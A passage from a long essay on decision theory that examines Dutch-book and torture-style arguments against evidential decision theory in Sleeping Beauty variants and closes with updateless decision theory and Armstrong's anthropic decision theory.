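| Monday's bet | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +$9 | +$9 | none |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth ½ × $22 − ½ × $20 = $1, so she accepts it whichever theory she follows.

Suppose she then wakes in a white room. She can rule out the last column, in which no room is white. In each of the other three, exactly one of her two awakenings is in a white room. SIA, the minimal rule, and SSA with both awakenings in the reference class therefore all give these three columns equal weight. Halfers and thirders agree here that each column has a probability of 1/3, so the probability that the second coin landed opposite is 2/3.

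Under CDT, she counts only the bet in front of her:

⅔ × $9 − ⅓ × $24 = −$2

She refuses. Under EDT, she also considers what her choice shows about the black room. The offer there is the same and the odds are the same, so if she accepts here, she very probably accepts there too. If the second coin landed opposite, she has woken or will wake in the black room, and wins twice:

⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = +$4

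She accepts. By the same reasoning she accepts in a black room, and she is sure to finish $2 down.

On Sunday she would have seen that always accepting the second bet is worth ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3. Accepting it whenever the bookmaker offers it brings −$24, +$18, +$18 and −$24 in the four columns. She rules out the last column if she is in a white room and the first if she is in a black room. Either way she excludes a $24 loss, which raises the average of the remaining three columns to +$4.

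The second step of the proof above no longer works. It relied on her choices in white rooms making no difference to the black-and-grey history, which never passes through a white room. But if her choice in the white room is evidence of her choice in the black one, supposing that she accepts in the white room also changes what she should expect to happen in that history.

Conitzer thinks that a thirder who follows CDT should describe the trouble as two mistakes. First, a follower of EDT counts the effects of her choice at every awakening like this one. Second, a halfer fails to give a world extra weight for each awakening in it that she can't distinguish from this one. If the awakenings that are alike are also indistinguishable, as in the usual Sleeping Beauty problem, the two mistakes cancel. White and black awakenings are alike but distinguishable, so only the first mistake remains.

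The bookmaker doesn't cheat. He needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty also knows, and she would act the same way even if he told her his whole plan on Sunday.

### Whether a white room is evidence about a black one

The argument assumes that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, which a defender of EDT could deny. Conitzer allows that it might not be in some versions of the story, such as one where a brain scan before the experiment shows that she decides in white rooms with one part of her brain and in black rooms with another. But he needs only one version in which EDT leads to a sure loss, so he can suppose instead that the scan shows room colour has no influence on her decisions.

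He also thinks we should expect the link by default. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we have a reason not to, such as her being deaf in her right ear.

The link doesn't have to be strong. With c now standing for the link between the two rooms, accepting is worth:

⅔ × $9 × (1 + c) − ⅓ × $24 = $6c − $2

This is positive whenever c is more than a third. A Beauty who thinks there is a fair chance that colour affects her choices will still take the bet.

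A more careful defender might appeal to how Tewolde and colleagues define EDT for these games. Their player compares acts in one situation while holding fixed what she does in every other situation. If Beauty holds fixed what she does in black rooms, accepting in a white room comes out $2 worse than refusing, whatever she does in black ones, so she refuses. This would make sense if she already knew what she does in black rooms. But then she could presumably know just as well what she does in other rooms exactly like this one, and her choice would be no evidence about those either. She would then choose as CDT recommends while holding a halfer's beliefs, and that combination loses money in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem. The defender needs her choice to be good evidence about an identical room but almost no evidence about one painted a different colour. The same brain with the same input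 must give the same output, whereas a new colour might change the output. That may justify setting c at 0.99 instead of 1, but not below a third.

Another solution is to change Beauty's beliefs again by restricting the reference class to her awakenings in white and black rooms, leaving out the grey ones. If the second coin landed grey, all of her awakenings in the class are in a white room, and if it landed opposite, half are. Her probability for opposite is then 1/2, the bet is worth ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3, and she refuses. Conitzer mentions this possibility but objects that leaving out the grey rooms is hard to justify except on the grounds that nobody offers a bet in them. Beauty's belief about the coin would then depend on which rooms bets are offered in.

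He also suggests that a follower of EDT might retreat to a narrower theory, which counts her act as evidence about the rest of the world but not about similar decisions by herself or others. He isn't sure the narrower theory can be made coherent. It would also remove the reason for staying silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a duplicate, one of the verdicts that attract people to EDT.

### The same bets without memory loss

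Conitzer gives a version in which nobody forgets anything. Two Beauties, White and Black, think alike and share a bank account. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black wakes with probability 1/4, and otherwise both wake at once in separate rooms. Each bet on opposite wins $9 if both are awake and loses $24 if only one is. They split the Sunday bet.

When White wakes, she thinks it twice as likely that both are awake as that she is alone. She expects Black to choose as she does, so she values accepting at ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4. The shared account again loses $2 whatever happens.

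A sure loss for a pair of people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who each reason correctly by CDT's standards end up worse off than they could have been. Conitzer replies that the two Beauties, unlike the prisoners, want exactly the same thing. To meet the objection that the bookmaker knows more than either Beauty, Conitzer can use two bookmakers who also share an account, and wake each of them along with one Beauty.

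The loss in this version also has little to do with the dispute between halfers and thirders. White has learned that White is awake, which is an ordinary fact about the world, and she updates on it in the ordinary way. She doesn't need a rule for self-locating belief, so no such rule could have protected her.

### A coloured slip of paper

A small change to the original problem has the same effect as Conitzer's rooms. In Technicolor Beauty, a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, the researchers toss an extra coin and show Beauty a slip of paper whenever she wakes. The extra coin determines whether the slip is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If the main coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday as usual.

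The colour has no bearing on the main coin, but under the minimal rule it changes what Beauty believes about the coin. When she sees red, she rules out the world where the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coin landed heads in one of them, so her probability for heads is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw blue.

She now takes Briggs's waking bet. Her choice on seeing red is evidence of her choice on seeing blue, so she values the bet at about $0.17, just as a thirder who follows EDT does. Combined with the Sunday bet, it again leaves her sure to lose $4.70. The minimal rule protected her only as long as her two awakenings were exactly alike, and real awakenings always differ in some detail, such as whether a dog is barking outside.

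The same thing happens with the calculator bet. Suppose there are a million copies of you, and each copy's calculator has a random twelve-digit serial number. If X is true, about 990,000 copies see "true", and if X is false, about 10,000 do. So somebody is about 99 times as likely to see "true" beside your serial number if X is true, and under the minimal rule your confidence in X rises to 99%. The serial number is irrelevant to the bet, so your choice is still evidence of what the other copies do, and you will again risk about $9,800 to win $1.

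Even the lottery player can make a win probable again by showing each copy a random twelve-digit number before it decides. If she pays and has won, a billion people see numbers, and the chance that at least one of them sees her particular number is about one in a thousand. If she pays and has lost, only she sees a number, and the chance is one in a trillion. Given that she pays, the probability that she has won therefore returns to 0.999.

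In the case of the promise to create people, those people know how they came to exist, so no number could give them the same evidence she has, and her probability stays at one in a million. This is the only one of the four cases in the table where the repair still works when an irrelevant detail is added.

### What a halfer can't learn

The details do no harm in one case, when the universe is so large that somebody sees "true" beside every possible serial number whether X is true or not. The number then rules nothing out, so your confidence in X stays at 1/2 and you make the right bets. But no other evidence can change your confidence either. You could check X on ten calculators, see "true" every time, and still have no opinion about X, because in a large enough universe someone sees ten wrong answers in a row.

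The main drawback of the repair is that you can learn nothing about which world you are in from evidence that someone is bound to see somewhere, as with Bostrom's physical constants. The general principle behind this, which Titelbaum called the Relevance Limiting Thesis, is that facts about who or when you are should never affect your beliefs about what the world is like. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss this principle and report that most people who work on the subject think it is false.

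Someone who cares about all her copies doesn't need these opinions, because counting everyone's winnings already gives her the right odds. But without them, a selfish person who sees "true" won't risk more than $1 to win $1, even though 99% of the people who see "true" are right when X is true and false equally often. It would be strange if she had to care about her copies to learn anything from a calculator.

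A halfer can't easily avoid betting too much without also losing the ability to learn from her evidence. If the universe is too small to repeat her exact evidence, she learns from the calculator as anyone else does, but then bets too much on what she has learned. If the universe is large enough to repeat that evidence everywhere, she bets sensibly but learns nothing. Her learning and betting therefore depend on whether people she will never meet are seeing the same things very far away.

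*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* draws a different conclusion. If avoiding Dutch books is the standard for choosing beliefs, the minimal rule fails it too, so the standard gives no reason to prefer that rule to SIA. This seems right as a reply to people who recommend halving because it protects EDT from Dutch books. But it doesn't help EDT, which is common to both losing combinations.

### A halfer defence from 2026

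*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) argues the other way. It defends the halfer position, claiming that EDT is the right theory for Beauty and that this is a reason to answer 1/2.

Zhang starts from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin produces one world with heads and one with tails, each with a weight of 1/2, so it seems natural for Beauty to give heads 1/2. Some physicists and philosophers have worried that this conflicts with the popular answer of 1/3 for an ordinary coin. Zhang thinks the answer is 1/2 for both. Besides repeating the usual halfer reply that we should count experiments rather than awakenings, Zhang argues that we should not treat the three possible awakenings as equally likely, since Beauty already knows that heads and Monday has a probability of 1/2 and that the two tails awakenings share the other half. Zhang compares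 this mistake to one by the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who thought the chance of getting at least one head in two tosses was 2/3 because the game could end in heads, tails then heads, or tails then tails. He treated these outcomes as equally likely, but the first is as likely as the other two together.

The argument about decisions begins with a Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening, the bookmaker offers her another bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer who follows CDT considers these bets fair, accepts them with a small bonus added, and loses about $5 either way. A halfer who follows EDT would lose $20 on tails over the two awakenings, so she values the waking bet at −$5 and refuses it.

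Zhang gives three reasons for blaming CDT:

- CDT suits choices that depend on facts already settled, as in Newcomb's problem, but on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made Tuesday's choice.
- A follower of CDT who foresaw the bets would do best to refuse to take part in the experiment at all.
- If tails meant a hundred awakenings, a halfer who followed CDT would still accept every time, and her losses would be enormous.

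None of these counts against CDT by itself. Under CDT, only an act's influence matters, and Monday's choice doesn't influence Tuesday's when a drug has erased the memory of it. Anyone who foresees a Dutch book has a reason to avoid it, including a follower of EDT who foresees Conitzer's. The hundred awakenings ruin only a follower of CDT who is also a halfer. A thirder would give heads a probability of 1/101, value each bet at about −$9.80, and refuse. Briggs had already shown Zhang's conclusion that halfers shouldn't follow CDT, and thirders can readily accept it.

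So the case for halving depends on EDT being safe when a halfer uses it. Zhang cites Conitzer's article but doesn't discuss its bets, and the defence fails against them. Zhang's Beauty updates by ordinary conditional probability, so in a white room she assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of the three remaining combinations. She also assumes that she makes the same decision at every awakening. These two premises are enough to make her take the bet.

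Zhang discusses Technicolor Beauty as an argument for thirding, and replies that seeing red and seeing blue aren't exclusive, since Beauty sees both if the coin lands tails. So heads can have a probability of 1/3 given red and 1/3 given blue without having a probability of 1/3 overall. The arithmetic is correct, but Beauty bets after she has seen the paper, and Zhang agrees that the probability of heads given what she has seen is 1/3. That is enough for Briggs's bets to cost her $4.70.

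Zhang also mentions the philosopher Darren Bradley's proposal that Beauty has only an even chance of seeing red if the coin landed tails, as though one of her awakenings had been picked at random. The probability of heads then stays at 1/2 when she sees the paper, and she refuses Briggs's bet. The proposal doesn't help with Conitzer's rooms, where she always wakes twice. The chance that a randomly picked awakening is in a white room is 1/2 in each of the three remaining combinations, so they are still equally likely, and she still accepts the bet.

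Zhang rejects the view that heads stays at 1/2 once Beauty learns that it is Monday, because the coin hasn't changed and ordinary updating should apply. Zhang's Beauty is therefore two-thirds confident of heads on Monday, so a bookmaker can make her lose with Draper and Pust's simpler Dutch book, which doesn't need coloured rooms.

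## Paying to make bad news less informative

Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case they call Torture in place of Newcomb's problem. Unlike the cases so far, it involves no bets or lotteries.

Kidnappers have locked John in a cell and tossed a fair coin where he can't see it. If it landed heads, they will let him go unharmed. If it landed tails, they will torture him. Before he finds out, they put him through two rounds of the following:

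- A light flashes. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with a 90% chance and red with a 10% chance. If it landed tails, these chances are reversed.
- If John sees green, he has nothing to decide.
- If he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it will certainly be red in any later round.
- The kidnappers erase his memory of the round.

John knows all this, and he is certain that he decides the same way whenever he sees red. He cares a little about money and far more about torture. He now sees a red light. Should he pay?

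He obviously shouldn't pay, because the coin has already landed and the dollar affects only a light. But paying changes how confident he should be that he faces torture. If he doesn't pay, the red light is 90% reliable, so he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, a red light in round 1 guarantees another in round 2, so the two flashes must be red and red or green and red. If both are red, the second is no evidence of anything, and the first makes torture 90% likely. If the first is green, the flashes cancel out and torture is 50% likely. John can't tell which case he is in, so his confidence in torture should be between 50% and 90%, which is less than if he doesn't pay. Paying is therefore good news, and under EDT he pays.

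To see where the good news comes from, suppose that the kidnappers do this to 2,000 people, and that the coin lands tails for half of them. Each person sees two flashes:

| | Nobody pays | Everyone who sees red pays |
|---|---|---|
| Red flashes, coin landed tails | 1,800 | 1,890 |
| Red flashes, coin landed heads | 200 | 290 |
| Share of red flashes that mean torture | 90% | 86.7% |
| Green flashes, coin landed tails | 200 | 110 |
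| Green flashes, coin landed heads | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| Share of green flashes that mean torture | 10% | 6.0% |
| Victims of torture | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The rigging affects only people who would otherwise have seen red and then green. There are 90 of them on each side of the coin, and paying turns their green flash into a red one. This adds the same number of red flashes to both sides, so a red flash becomes weaker evidence of torture. It also removes the same number of green flashes from both sides, which makes a green flash better news. Whichever colour they see, payers are less likely to be tortured than non-payers who see the same colour, even though the kidnappers torture just as many payers as non-payers overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

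If John would give a million dollars to escape certain torture, lowering his confidence in torture from 90% to 86.7% is worth about $33,000 to him, and he would pay up to about $17,000 each time he saw red. The drop grows with the number of rounds. With a hundred rounds, paying would lower his confidence from 90% to about 52%, because every flash after the first red one would also be red.

### What the dollar buys in each round

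All the reassurance John gets from paying comes from the possibility that this is round 2, when paying the dollar has no effect. If this is round 1, paying rigs the next light, but the current one isn't rigged, so he should be 90% confident of torture whether he pays or not. If this is round 2, there is no later light to rig. But paying is still evidence that he would have paid in round 1 if he had seen red then. In that case the current flash may be fake, and his confidence in torture falls to about 84%.

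Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone who gets painful migraines. A company predicts them and sends a warning the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Paying the fee doesn't prevent any migraines, and even EDT advises against it. But once a warning arrives, the person would be glad to learn that they had paid the fee. John is in effect paying now for evidence that he paid earlier.

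EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information altogether. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay a fee not to look. If you look, EDT will tell you to take both boxes whatever you see, so you should expect to find the opaque box empty. If you don't look, you will take only the opaque box and can expect it to contain a million dollars. Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that, with a 90% reliable predictor, a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's well-known theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before deciding.

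Isaacs and Levinstein think paying not to look is less embarrassing than Torture. The person who pays not to look is preventing her later self from making a choice she now hopes she won't make. John has no later choice to protect, since nothing he does in the cell affects what happens to him afterwards. They also prefer Torture to XOR Blackmail, because the letter in XOR Blackmail comes from an extraordinary predictor, whereas John only has to predict himself and tampers directly with the signal he is relying on.

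### Bright and dim lights

One of the update rules does save John's dollar. Under minimal-reference-class SSA, John rules out only the worlds with two green flashes when he sees red. The chance of at least one red flash is 0.99 if the coin landed tails and 0.19 if it landed heads. His confidence in torture should then be:

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.495 / 0.59 ≈ 0.839

Paying doesn't change these figures, because John can rig the light only after he has seen red, so paying can't affect whether he sees red at least once. He assigns torture a probability of 83.9% whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his money.

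This protection depends on the two red flashes looking exactly alike, and Isaacs and Levinstein remove it with the same trick that Titelbaum used in Technicolor Beauty. The kidnappers toss a second fair coin. If it lands heads, the first flash is bright and the second is dim, and if it lands tails, the first is dim and the second is bright. John can no longer have the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. He now rules out every world without a dim red light, and the chance of seeing one depends on whether he pays:

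| | Chance of a dim red light, tails | Chance, heads | Confidence in torture on seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't pay | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| He pays | ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.945 | ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.19 = 0.145 | 0.945 / 1.09 ≈ 0.867 |

The two terms in the second row correspond to the dim light coming first and coming second. If it comes second, the light may be red because John rigged it.

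All the major update rules agree on these figures, because John sees two flashes whatever happens and the two never look alike. Isaacs and Levinstein consider his uncertainty about the round as ordinary as not knowing exactly what time it is. This undermines attempts to repair EDT by changing how people update, because switching to another major rule would leave the figures the same.

### A twin in place of memory loss

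Some philosophers regard losing one's memory as a failure of rationality, and may not care what a theory recommends to someone who has lost theirs. For them, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a version in which John has a twin and both are sure they will choose alike. Isaacs and Levinstein don't work out the details, but the case could go like this. One coin decides what happens to both twins. The kidnappers show a light to one twin and then to the other, in a random order that neither knows. A twin who sees a red light may pay $1 to make any later light red.

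As before, when John sees red, he should be 90% confident of torture if he refuses to pay and 86.7% confident if he pays. But he now has no power over his own light. If he is first, his dollar can only give his brother a frightening red light, and if he is second, it does nothing. He pays because paying suggests that his brother pays too, in which case his own red light may be fake.

The minimal rule doesn't help in this version, even if the lights are equally bright. John knows which twin he is, so his evidence is ordinary, like White's in Conitzer's version with two Beauties.

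### "Why ain'cha rich?" turned round

Ahmed and Price (2011) defend EDT in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. They argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxers will get more on average, so CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Isaacs and Levinstein make the same argument against EDT. In the example with 2,000 captives, those who pay lose $2,180 in total, and the kidnappers torture 1,000 of them. The kidnappers also torture 1,000 when nobody pays. Non-payers foreseeably do better on average, so EDT commits its followers to the worse option.

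Two-boxers have an excuse for ending up poorer than one-boxers, which Wells illustrates with a variant of Newcomb's problem. An observer puts a million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes and leaves it empty if you don't. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, one-boxers will be richer, but that's because the observer favours blue eyes. Each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Two-boxers say that the predictor in the original problem favours one-boxers in the same way. A payer in Torture has no such excuse, because a fair coin gives payers and non-payers the same chances.

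An evidentialist could object to the way these figures group people. Arif Ahmed, who has defended EDT, thinks that a comparison should include only people who have the same information when they choose. In the version with bright and dim lights, 1,090 of 2,000 payers see a dim red light, and the kidnappers torture 945 of them (86.7%). Of 2,000 non-payers, 1,000 see one, and the kidnappers torture 900 of them (90%). Among people who see a dim red light, then, payers do better, but only because rigging the lights has added 90 people to their group, half of them safe. In Newcomb's problem, everyone who faces the boxes has the same information, so one-boxers can make their point by counting everybody.

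Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, argues that grouping people by their information amounts to assuming EDT. He would prefer to compare people whose situations are alike in every relevant respect outside their control. In Newcomb's problem, this means comparing only people with the same amount in the opaque box, and two-boxers then get $1,000 more. He admits that he can't justify this grouping without assuming something evidentialists reject, and concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

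If Schwarz is right, Torture doesn't refute EDT in this way, but EDT also loses one of its main supports. That argument appealed to people because it seemed to need no theory about whom to compare, and in Torture the simple count goes against EDT. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow suggests that two-boxers look at how much wealth people create in the long run rather than how much they end up with. John's payment also fails that test.

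### Three games with predictors

Other philosophers have looked for games in which followers of EDT end up poorer. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argued that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and that EDT violates this principle. In his best-known example, which Wells sets out, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, you must bet either on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. A perfect predictor first tells you whether you will win your bet. EDT favours the Red Sox whatever she says, because winning $2 is better than winning $1, and losing $1 is better than losing $2. If you follow EDT, you therefore always bet on the Red Sox and lose an average of 70 cents per game, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

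Ahmed and Price replied that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when a belief in backward causation makes sense. They also objected that it averages over the wrong set of acts. Before you hear the prediction, you expect to lose by betting on the Red Sox, but EDT recommends that bet only after you hear it. Among people who have heard the same prediction, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better. Wells accepts this reply and adds that the example doesn't clearly favour CDT either. Suppose a follower of CDT hears that she will lose, and expects to bet on the Yankees. She should then expect the Yankees to lose, which gives her a reason to bet on the Red Sox instead.

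Wells designed his own game to avoid these problems. A fair coin has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying sounds absurd, but a predictor has also set a light. If the box contains the cheque and she predicted that you would take it for free, the light is on. If it contains the bill and she predicted that you would pay, the light is off. Otherwise she tossed a coin to set the light. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look. If the predictor is perfect, the news values are:

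| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT who looks will pay for the box whatever she sees. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives them equal opportunities, so Wells concludes that EDT is to blame.

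Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells's example could stand for any of four decision problems, and that Wells's claim is true in none of them because followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Weatherson, in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the two players have different evidence at the start, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Isaacs and Levinstein share this objection. Weatherson thinks it proves too much, since one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box.

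Another reply to Wells is that a follower of EDT loses only because she can't commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that a follower of CDT can't commit herself either, so this can't explain why the follower of EDT does worse.

Weatherson's game avoids the complaint about different evidence. A player sees how a fair coin landed and then publicly says "Up" or "Down". A demon who can't see the coin, but who has predicted the player's strategy, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

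| Coin | Player says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she says "Up", the demon will have predicted it and will have to guess at random, so she can expect 34. If she says "Down", the demon will have predicted that and will guess tails, so she will get 44. She therefore says "Down", so her answer always reveals how the coin landed, and she averages 42. A follower of the causal theory that Gallow defends says "Up" both times, so the demon always guesses at random and she averages 127. After tails, both players know they would have said "Up" after heads and believe that the demon predicted this, so the gap in their averages doesn't come from different evidence.

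Weatherson's target is the argument from riches, which he thinks evidentialists can't consistently use. He doesn't conclude that EDT is false. Some other causal theories also recommend "Down" after tails, and if the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the follower of EDT would do better on average, although neither player would have any reason to choose differently.

All three games include a predictor, and an evidentialist can say that predictors make averages hard to interpret. Torture has no predictor. It also doesn't depend on long-run averages, because however the coin landed, a payer is worse off than if he had refused.

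### Denying the link between the rounds

John's payment is good news only if it is evidence of what he does in the other round. Otherwise, EDT would advise him to keep his dollar, so a defender of EDT might deny that the payment is such evidence.

Denying the link is hard when the two red lights look the same, and calling it weak isn't enough. Isaacs and Levinstein assume for simplicity that John is certain he decides the same way in both rounds, but they say that the case works without certainty. If torture is as bad for John as losing a million dollars, and paying now raises the probability that he pays in the other round by just one in ten thousand, the news is still worth about $3 to him and costs him about $1. Conitzer's bets in the white and black rooms, by comparison, work only if the link is more than a third. A defender who says that there is no link also gives up, as she would have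 in Conitzer's case, the reason for staying silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a duplicate.

She can say more when the lights differ in brightness. Isaacs and Levinstein say that John would rather pay at every red light than pay only at bright ones or only at dim ones. The arithmetic doesn't seem to support this. Suppose John sees a dim red light. If it is a fake, he rigged it after seeing a bright one. So if he pays only at bright lights, the dim light is as likely to be a fake as it would be if he paid at both. His confidence in torture is again 86.7%, and he saves money. The best news for him would therefore be that he pays only at bright lights. Paying at this dim light is good news only because it suggests that he pays at bright ones.

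This doesn't rescue EDT in the case as they describe it, because John is certain that he treats all red lights alike. It does mean that, like Conitzer's case, the version that defeats the minimal rule depends on a link between situations that look different. Someone who rejects that link can combine EDT with the minimal rule, and John then keeps his dollar. But she must reject it almost completely, and it is hard to believe that John's response to a dim light is no evidence at all about his response to a bright one.

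Isaacs and Levinstein argue that an older proposal, the "tickle defence", which relies on the agent's awareness of his own motives, can't remove the link. But they accept that another older proposal, a ratifiability requirement, would plausibly stop John from paying.

### Ahmed's sense of "ostrich-like"

A defender might accept that John pays but deny that this makes EDT ostrich-like. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, distinguishes several meanings of "ostrich-like", some of which apply to every standard theory and others not even to EDT. Ahmed prefers to call a theory ostrich-like if it recommends manipulating your own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is wonderful.

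EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Before you take it, you can see that people who take it have the same problems as everyone else, so learning that you will take it isn't good news. John's case is different because he doesn't deceive himself. If he pays, his evidence supports 86.7% confidence in torture. So Torture doesn't show that EDT is ostrich-like in Ahmed's sense.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT rejects the pill, and they don't want to argue about the word. They object that John pays for a lower probability of torture without getting a lower chance of it. A defender of EDT could answer that John has no other kind of probability available in the cell, and that he should do whatever goes with the best outlook given what he knows. But John could have worked this out before the first flash. At that point torture is 50% likely whether or not he is going to pay, and he can expect to spend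 $1.09 rigging the lights. If he follows EDT, he would then pay up to $1.09 to have someone disconnect the switch.

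## Choosing whole policies in advance

Before the first flash, John would pay to have the switch disconnected, but once he sees a red light, he pays to use it. Beauty, the lottery player and the people with calculators could likewise each see beforehand that EDT was going to recommend a losing choice. One repair is for the agent to work out which plan looks best ex ante and then carry out her part of it, even if it no longer looks best when the time comes.

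Wei Dai invented the general theory, called updateless decision theory. According to the Alignment Forum's *updateless decision theory*, it recommends the best policy as judged by the agent's prior beliefs, where a policy assigns an act to every observation she might make. Updateless EDT is the version that uses EDT to judge the policies. Write o for an observation, a for an act, π for a policy and u(w) for the value of a world w, and let Pr be the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. Then:

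Ordinary EDT: having observed o, choose the act a with the highest Σ Pr(w | o, a) · u(w)

Updateless EDT: choose the policy π with the highest Σ Pr(w | π) · u(w), and on observing o, do π(o)

Under the second rule, the agent uses her observation only to determine which part of the policy to carry out. She doesn't need a probability for being a particular copy. Copies affect the calculation only through u(w), which includes whatever they all win or lose in that world, so she can choose without first deciding whether halfers or thirders are right.

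It isn't obvious what an agent should condition on if she chooses one act at a time without updating, though this might seem simpler than considering whole policies. The essay *conditioning on conditionals* describes the difficulty. The agent wants to suppose that she does a certain thing if she sees red, without supposing that she sees red.

Suppose you'll see a red light if a fair coin lands tails, and you are 90% sure that you would then pay. On the simplest reading, "if I see red, I refuse" is false only if you see red and pay, which has a probability of 45%. Ruling that out leaves 50% for heads and 5% for tails with a refusal, so the probability of tails falls to about 9%. Supposing "if I see red, I pay" instead puts it at about 47%. If tails is bad, refusing therefore looks like good news about the coin, even though it has nothing to do with how the coin lands. You can avoid this by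 treating the policy as a fact about you that holds whichever way the coin lands, because people who would refuse see red as often as people who would pay.

### The earlier cases again

Judged as policies, paying for the copying machine is worth −£99 and refusing is worth £1, the same values as under the minimal rule.

A case from the discussion of Christiano's bet has smaller numbers. You have $10 to give to a charity, but could instead spend it on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning the charity $100. If you win, you'll make 1,000 copies of yourself in the state of mind you are in now. Under SIA, if you follow this plan, your chance of having won is (1,001 × 0.01) / (1,001 × 0.01 + 0.99), or 91%, so EDT values the ticket at $91. As a policy, buying the ticket is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1, so giving the charity your $10 is better.

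On the calculator bet, choosing a policy means leaving X at 50% and counting every copy's winnings, which gives Christiano's limit of 99 to 1. If you care only about your own winnings, and stand to win $1 or lose $L, the policy of accepting whenever you see "true" is worth:

½ × 0.99 × $1 − ½ × 0.01 × $L

The limit is again $99, so a selfish person in a huge universe can use her calculator, which she couldn't do under the minimal rule. She doesn't need to change her opinion of X, because a policy of accepting on "true" and refusing on "false" already uses the evidence.

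The best of Beauty's four policies for Briggs's bets is to take only the Sunday bet, which is worth $0.15. With Conitzer's coloured rooms, accepting the second bet in both colours is worth −$3, and accepting it in only one is worth (−$24 + $9 + $9) / 4 = −$1.50, so she refuses it in both. Because a policy specifies her choice for each colour, she doesn't need to ask whether her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one.

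John should keep his dollar, since a policy of paying at red lights costs money and leaves his chance of torture at 50%.

The small changes that made the minimal rule fail do not alter these answers. Serial numbers, coloured paper and lights of different brightness give the agent more policies to compare, but none of the new policies does better. If she may refuse any bet, a bookmaker also cannot sell her a package that loses money in every world, because refusing everything is itself a policy and costs nothing.

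### What a coupon is worth to Beauty

To apply updateless EDT, Beauty has to know how good each world is, which is hard to judge when there are copies. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, developed a closely related theory that shows this difficulty. Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks the most she should pay for it, without first asking how likely she thinks tails is.

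He starts with what she would want on Sunday. If every pound goes to a cause she cares about, the second coupon after tails is worth as much as the first. At a price of x, buying is worth:

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should pay up to £2/3. If she cares instead about the average welfare of her awakenings, she should pay at most £1/2.

| What Beauty values | Result after heads | Result after tails | Highest price |
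|---|---|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of her copies | −x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| The average welfare of her copies and 98 other people | −x/99 | 2(1 − x)/100 | about £0.66 |
| Herself, identified by her body | −x or 0, equally likely | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

The price in the third row equals the probability of tails that SSA gives when the reference class contains the same 98 others. Armstrong takes this as a sign that deciding whom to include in a reference class resembles an older problem for people who value average welfare, which is that their choices depend on whose welfare they average.

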